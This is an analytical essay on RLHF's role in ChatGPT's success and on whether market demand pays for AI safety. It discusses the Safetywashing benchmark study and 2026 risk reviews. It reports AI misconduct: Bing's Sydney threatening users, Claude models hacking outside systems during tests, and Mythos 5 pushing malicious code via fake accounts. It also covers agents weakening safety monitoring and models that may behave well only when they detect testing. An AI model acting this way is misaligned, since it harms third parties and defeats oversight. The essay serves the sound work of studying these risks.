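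There is also a theoretical argument for going beyond imitation. Goldberg (2023), an NLP researcher, was at first puzzled that human-written answers weren't enough, but came to think that models like ChatGPT need reinforcement learning. Goldberg argues that a person's answer may contain facts the model doesn't know, so imitating it teaches the model to state things it has no basis for. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and can reward it for admitting ignorance. This argument is an objection to Christiano's "good dialogues" if people write them, but a weaker objection to text-davinci-002, which was trained partly on model-written answers.

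Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. One commenter pointed out that a company can learn little from scores on ordinary tasks about what happens when hostile users set out to embarrass it. Two chatbots might both give answers that nearly always rate 6 out of 7, except that one gives an appalling answer, rated 1, once in 1,000 replies and the other once in 100,000. Their average ratings would differ by about 0.005. In a million replies, though, the first would give about 1,000 appalling answers and the second about ten, so a company might be willing to release only the second.

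Later measurements provide a little evidence. Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to its supervised version, which is hard to reconcile with the "nearly as well" claim, although the two models' training prompts also differed. Tülu 3 is more direct evidence about controlling what a chatbot says. Habryka had expected supervised data to be a far more painful way to stop a chatbot saying things its developer didn't want, but supervised training had already given Tülu 3 a high safety score. Preference tuning then greatly improved its answers to open-ended requests, but its safety score fell.

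But Tülu 3's developers could get good safety examples from GPT-4o and other OpenAI models, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. In 2022, people would have had to write the examples. OpenAI's contractors had already written thousands of responses for InstructGPT, so writing them was affordable, but nobody has shown that training on them would have produced a chatbot as well behaved as ChatGPT.

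### Why the API models didn't take off

Models that followed instructions had been available on OpenAI's API for almost two years before ChatGPT, and text-davinci-002 for more than half a year. Customers used them, but they caused no public sensation. Several people concluded that ChatGPT succeeded more because of its free chat window than because of its training, since if good instruction-following had been enough, the excitement should have come earlier.

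This is decent evidence that the interface mattered, but much weaker evidence that RLHF didn't matter. The API was a paid service for developers, and text-davinci-003 arrived only days before ChatGPT, so the public never got to choose between a free supervised chatbot and a free RLHF-trained one. ChatGPT also seemed to keep track of longer conversations. Some users thought this was a major improvement, and it probably had nothing to do with RLHF.

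RLHF and the chat window may both have been necessary. If neither of two founders could have built a company alone, removing either one would have lost the whole company, so their separate counterfactual impacts add up to twice what the company achieved. If RLHF and the chat window were related in this way, evidence that the window was essential would not reduce RLHF's impact.

Soon afterwards, Reuters reported that analysts had called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application on record. Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. The news was better evidence of how much ChatGPT mattered than of why it succeeded.

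### What Sydney showed

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Users soon began calling it by its internal name, Sydney, and it insulted and threatened some of them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, guessed that Microsoft had rushed the release, using a powerful OpenAI model without OpenAI's RLHF, perhaps after a quick round of supervised training on old chat data. Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote about the episode, had suspected something similar but presented the idea as speculation.

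Habryka treated the guess as new evidence. If it was right, Sydney was what a company got from the next best method after RLHF, and he considered the result economically unviable. ChatGPT had faced similarly hostile users for months with much less trouble. Another participant replied that Sydney looked like a badly trained supervised model, because it repeated itself a lot and text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, neither of which had used RLHF, did not. Habryka thought this plausible, but offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, it would still fail much worse than ChatGPT.

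Later disclosures haven't settled how Microsoft trained Sydney. Branwen's *'Bing Sydney AI' directory* lists two press reports from 2023 that seem to conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that it would take time to reduce bizarre answers, and that Microsoft released the chatbot anyway. This fits Branwen's guess but doesn't confirm it, since a model that has had some RLHF can still need more. In The New Yorker, Charles Duhigg wrote that Microsoft did use RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers. Branwen suspected that Duhigg's sources were describing work done after Sydney's troubles, but allowed that Microsoft might have used RLHF badly before the launch.

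Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at the time, said in a 2026 interview with Latent Space that his team had put a lot of effort into Sydney's personality. He said they had made it slightly edgy on purpose, because a polite chatbot with an edge draws people in. He didn't say whether they had used RLHF. If the developers wanted an edgy character, some of Sydney's behaviour reflects their aims and isn't evidence of what their method could do.

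Parakhin also said that Microsoft had first released Sydney in India, on a model it had built with Nvidia. Months before the main launch, the chatbot told a user there named Gupta that nobody would believe him and that he was "irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). So an earlier version, possibly running on a different model, had shown hostility similar to that in the later exchanges. This suggests that something in Microsoft's own training or instructions played a part, and that the absence of OpenAI's RLHF was not the whole explanation.

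It also undermines the claim by Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Parakhin said in 2023 that about a year of use, mostly in India and Indonesia, had brought no complaints of this kind, but in the 2026 interview he recalled users complaining that the chatbot was gaslighting them.

Sydney and ChatGPT therefore differed in their base model, intended personality, access to web search and the company that trained them, and perhaps also in RLHF. Microsoft's first response was to limit the length of conversations. Christiano expected companies to find crude fixes of this kind, though this one also made the product worse.

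### Credit and blame

Another commenter pointed out to Christiano a problem with his defence. His work made no difference if people would have developed RLHF anyway, but if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for whatever it did to speed up AI.

Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters even if it was bound to happen. To make this more precise, let $d$ be the number of months by which safety researchers brought RLHF forward, $b$ the benefit to safety of each month and $c$ the harm. Their net effect is

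$$d\,(b - c)$$

The more inevitable RLHF was, the smaller $d$ is, and a smaller $d$ reduces credit and blame in the same proportion. Whether the work was good or bad depends on whether $b$ is larger than $c$, not on how inevitable it was. Someone who calls RLHF inevitable when discussing its harms but a vital contribution when discussing its benefits is using two different values of $d$.

Habryka made roughly this complaint, recalling that people who defended RLHF research before ChatGPT had said it was unlikely to happen without them and had doubted that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. He also recalled, though he admitted he might be wrong, that Christiano had argued that if RLHF were so valuable to companies, more of their own researchers would already be working on it. Christiano replied that he had always expected others to do RLHF eventually, and that the point was to start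 sooner on what came next.

Christiano's case therefore depends on a large $b$. The early years should have let safety researchers work on harder problems, such as supervising AI whose work people can't check. But he acknowledged that most of the follow-up research hadn't worked well with models of GPT-3's size. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides for a human judge, to become interesting with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that worked at smaller scale. Christiano called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work. It seems stronger than the argument about ChatGPT, because it holds even if RLHF didn't speed anything up.

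To blame safety researchers for ChatGPT and the race that followed, Habryka has to say that companies wouldn't soon have found RLHF or an adequate substitute without them. In that case, safety researchers also deserve much of the credit for chatbots that behave better than Sydney did, and commercial incentives deserve less. He can accept this and still think the harm outweighed the benefit, if making chatbots pleasant does little for high-stakes alignment.

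## Whether demand for useful products pays for the rest of safety

Customers wanted most of what RLHF did for chatbots, so companies had a reason to pay for it. Optimists expect the same demand to fund much of the safety work that more powerful systems will need. Unreliable products sell badly, and making them reliable may also make them safer. Critics reply that buyers pay only to fix problems that affect them and that they can detect, which leaves out many of the worst harms. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Newer models behaved better than older ones when researchers replayed a test that had gone badly wrong, but outside reviewers thought the risk of catastrophe was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one.

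### The commercial case for safety

Before OpenAI released GPT-4, volunteers tested a version trained only to be helpful. One of them, Nathan Labenz, found it "totally amoral". It once proposed assassinating people to hold back AI research. OpenAI could hardly have sold this version to businesses, so the company had a commercial reason to pay for further training.

Optimists call an investment an alignment windfall if a company expects it to raise profits within 3 to 12 months and also to help align very powerful AI later. An alignment tax, by contrast, lowers profits.

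Elicit, which sells an AI research assistant, is another example. Its customers risk their reputations when they rely on its claims, so an answer that only sounds plausible is no use to them. Elicit breaks each research task into small steps, modelled on the strict procedures that medical researchers use to review studies. People can check each step, which makes the system both more accurate and easier to supervise.

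A negative alignment tax, where a safety technique also makes the model more capable, is better for safety than no tax at all. Companies have no particular reason to adopt a technique that leaves capability unchanged, but competition pushes every developer to adopt one that improves it, including developers who don't care about safety. Optimists think RLHF spread among the leading companies this way. They also point to o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It was better than GPT-4o at maths and scored about four times as high on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

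The argument also relies on incentives other than demand from today's customers. Laws can make unsafe products more expensive. Companies can also profit more from safe products by publicising them, and Volvo, for example, spent decades advertising crumple zones and airbags. Investors also react to visible mistakes. Google's parent company briefly lost about $100 billion in market value after an advert for its chatbot contained a factual error.

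Experience with current models also offers some support. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned". Other researchers say that models have shown little sign of scheming or colluding with each other, so developers can use one model to monitor another. Hubinger also writes that training models only to predict text hasn't turned them into agents with goals of their own, an old fear, even in much larger models. But he never expected most of the difficulty to come from there, and he remains very worried about future systems.

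### What a negative tax leaves out

The tax on a whole training method can be negative while the tax on its safety part is positive. Suppose a base model would earn a company $10 million, a version trained only for helpfulness $100 million, and a version trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness $95 million. Compared with the base model, the full training has a tax of minus $85 million. But the company can stop at the helpful version, and adding harmlessness training costs it $5 million. InstructGPT's negative tax came from helpfulness training, because OpenAI hadn't yet trained it to refuse harmful requests.

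Optimists can reply that the helpful version would earn far less than $100 million once it started suggesting assassinations. If scandals and lawsuits cut its earnings to $60 million, adding harmlessness gains the company $35 million. This is a good reply for faults that cause scandals, but fear of scandal gives the company no reason to fix other faults.

Alignment work can pay for itself and still be a worse investment than the alternatives. If $10 million of alignment work raises income by $12 million, but the same money spent on computing power would have raised it by $20 million, a company under pressure will cut the alignment work first.

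A negative alignment tax on today's products also doesn't show that safe systems are the cheapest powerful systems to build. Suppose alignment research lowers the cost of building a safe and extremely capable AI from $100 billion to $60 billion, and some of the same techniques lower the cost of a dangerous one from $50 billion to $40 billion. The research has made AI more useful and narrowed the gap, but a developer who ignores the danger still saves $20 billion.

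Optimists mostly accept this, but they hope for a technique whose safety and capability can't be separated, so that anyone who removed the safety would lose the capability too. For example, they suggest building concern for other people's interests into an AI's own goals, because they suspect that many social skills depend on such concern. So far this is speculation. RLHF doesn't tie safety to capability in this way, since a developer can use the same procedure to train a model that helps with anything.

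### Harms that buyers don't pay for

How much a company will spend on preventing a harm depends on how much of the harm it would bear itself. Let $p$ be the probability of an accident, $H$ the damage it would do, and $s$ the fraction of that damage that reaches the company through lost sales, lawsuits and fines. Preventing the accident is worth

$$pH \text{ to society, but only } psH \text{ to the company.}$$

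Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. Preventing it is worth $1 billion a year to society. A company worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so it bears at most 5% of the damage ($s \le 0.05$). It therefore has a financial reason to spend at most $50 million a year on prevention, even if the law makes it liable for all the damage.

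For an assistant that mistranslates contracts, $s$ may be fairly large, because the customers who suffer can switch to another product. It is smaller when the harm comes late, as with the flattery that GPT-4o's users initially rated highly. It can be close to zero when nobody notices the fault. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a safeguard against help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and ordinary customers had no reason to complain about it, since it didn't make the product any worse for them.

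AI models can also harm people who never bought anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. This makes the models' conduct less alarming, but it did not reduce the harm to the systems' owners.

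Such harms can become expensive for a company once they are public. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. So disclosure can raise $s$ a lot.

A company can only disclose incidents it has found. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases. Its staff discovered the fourth only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, which independently assesses risks from AI models. That incident had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In the meantime, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low, partly because weeks of deployment had passed without a major incident. The January case happened in testing,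 so it doesn't contradict that statement, but it shows that a period with no known incidents can include one that nobody has found yet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is good evidence that such cases were rare in its own work.

Companies sometimes pay for safety that customers don't reward. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of steps that had cost the company money. The list includes strict safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the release of the Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these steps were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations compelled Anthropic to take them.

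If Amodei is right, the list is evidence against relying on demand. It means some safety measures carry a positive tax, which Anthropic accepted because of its managers' convictions or outside pressure. A competitor with different managers might not accept it. Calvin's own list suggests that those convictions have limits. For example, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and argued that a company influences the rest of the industry much more when its models are among the best. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

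### Which safety scores rise with capability

If ordinary progress improves safety, more capable models should do better on safety tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for dozens of models in *Safetywashing*. Most of the group worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They collected results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths, including MMLU and HellaSwag, for 27 base models and 26 chat models. They put the results in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If $PC_1$ is the list of weights, model $i$ has the score

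$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This one number accounted for 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. Models that were good at one test were usually good at the others. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, for example, scored 1.10, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 4.58.

For each safety test, Ren and colleagues turned the scores round where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They then calculated the Spearman correlation with capability, which compares rankings instead of raw scores. With $n$ models and no ties, it is

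$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety. Two of the differences are 1 and the others are 0, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100% and opposite ones −100%. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Test | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability (%) |
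|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers more questions about long texts correctly | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Gives better answers in conversation | 78.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins more votes from users | 62.1 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups more equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists more attempts to get past its safeguards | −31.4 |
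| MACHIAVELLI | Commits fewer ethical violations in text adventure games | −53.0 |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Knows less that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5 |

The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that correlates with the capability score at 80% measures little beyond capability. Ren and colleagues put about half of the safety tests they examined in this group. They got similar results when they used training compute instead of the capability score.

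The choice of formula can decide which group a test falls into. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the average of $(c - o)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always states 100% confidence. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the overconfident second model gets a better Brier score (0.05 versus 0.09) because it makes fewer mistakes. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had only 20.1%. By the calibration-only measure, chat models were on average worse calibrated than base models.

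Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. A company that trains a larger model will usually get a higher TruthfulQA score and can advertise the model as safer, even if it has done nothing specifically for safety. They add that overall risk may not fall, because more capable models also have more knowledge that people could misuse.

An optimist can read the same results as good news, since models seem to become more truthful and better at answering users without special effort. Ren and colleagues partly agree: if a test captures a desirable property and its scores rise with capability, they expect future models to improve on it anyway, and they advise safety researchers to work on something else. They disagree with the optimist about whether the test captures the property. TruthfulQA rewards a model for knowing that a cough can't stop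 a heart attack, which is little evidence of whether the model would deceive someone when it had a reason to.

A correlation between models doesn't prove that capability caused the higher scores, since developers with more money for computing may also have fine-tuned more carefully. But differences in fine-tuning probably explain only a small part of the correlation, because the base models, which had no such fine-tuning, showed much the same pattern. Their correlations were 69.7% for TruthfulQA, 64.2% for MT-Bench and −65.6% for sycophancy.

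The negative results have limits as well. WMDP is a knowledge quiz scored in reverse, so its correlation was bound to be strongly negative. The other negative correlations come from models of early 2024, and a new method can change them. If every developer adopted a good defence against jailbreaks, resistance might start to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change.

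More recent figures are less systematic. The Stanford study of 50 known weaknesses found a similar split: many became less severe in newer models, while sycophancy got worse. A proper update would need safety scores for the leading models, but according to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that their developers consistently report results on capability tests and give no results for most safety tests. This is roughly what one would expect if customers mainly compare models on capability.

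### How agents behaved when a test went wrong

Ren and colleagues tentatively suggested that ETHICS tests a model's moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it tends to behave. An incident in July 2026 fits this distinction well.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and switched off the model's usual safeguards against hacking. The model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software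 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulated copies for AISI. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

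So the model could often recognise the harm but went ahead anyway. Better knowledge of ethics, which tends to come with capability, wouldn't have been enough to prevent this. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Optimists can reasonably answer that customers will pay to remove this fault, since no business wants an agent that attacks a stranger's software while working for it. Newer Claude models did attack less often in AISI's replays, which is what commercial pressure should produce.

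However, the newer models also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. The overall attack rate is consistent with either explanation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new model attacks in 10% of replays. It may attack at the same rate in real use. But if it suspects a test in 80% of replays and never attacks in those, it must attack in half of the rest, and it might do the same in real use, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

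Järviniemi and colleagues similarly recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise a model could excuse almost anything by claiming that no real people were involved, and its stated reasons would be little help to anyone monitoring it.

### Work that nobody can check

Customers, raters and reward models can push a system towards better work only if they can distinguish it from worse work. When they can't, they reward work that only looks good. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks has already produced a version of this problem. According to Hubinger's post, models that learned to cheat on such tasks in realistic training went on to misbehave badly in other ways.

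Buyers who can't check a product's safety themselves will pay more for assurance, but only if somebody can tell safe products from unsafe ones. An airline can't inspect every weld in an aircraft, so it pays for one with a trusted certificate. Suppose a safe AI system costs $100 to supply and is worth $130 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs $80 and is worth $60. If the buyer can't tell them apart and thinks each equally likely, it will pay at most $95. At that price the safe supplier loses $5 on each sale and the unsafe one makes $15. Economists call this a lemons problem, and it can drive the safe product out of the market even though buyers would have paid enough for it if they could identify it.

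Good tests would solve this, but tests for misalignment are hard to interpret. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, raised the problem after reading Anthropic's published safety findings on Claude Opus 4. Nostalgebraist doubted that the model was dangerous, but kept wondering whether a deceptive model would have produced the same findings. To see why this matters, suppose a company starts with a 5% suspicion that its model is deceptive. A safe model would pass its tests 95% of the time, and a deceptive one, trying to look safe, 80% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is deceptive becomes

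$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.95} \approx 0.042$$

The tests have reduced the suspicion from 5% to 4.2%, and would have reduced it much further if deceptive models rarely passed. Cotra also points out that when companies report results on alignment tests, outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes beyond test scores. It argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it had. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in its previous report. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more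 often than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed this part of the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and that its methods might not have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

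If they are right, the main thing preventing a catastrophe is the limited capability of current assistants rather than their good behaviour. Companies make money by removing that limit, so demand for better products will weaken this protection unless alignment training and safeguards improve quickly enough to replace it.

That protection may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to the company's data, examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
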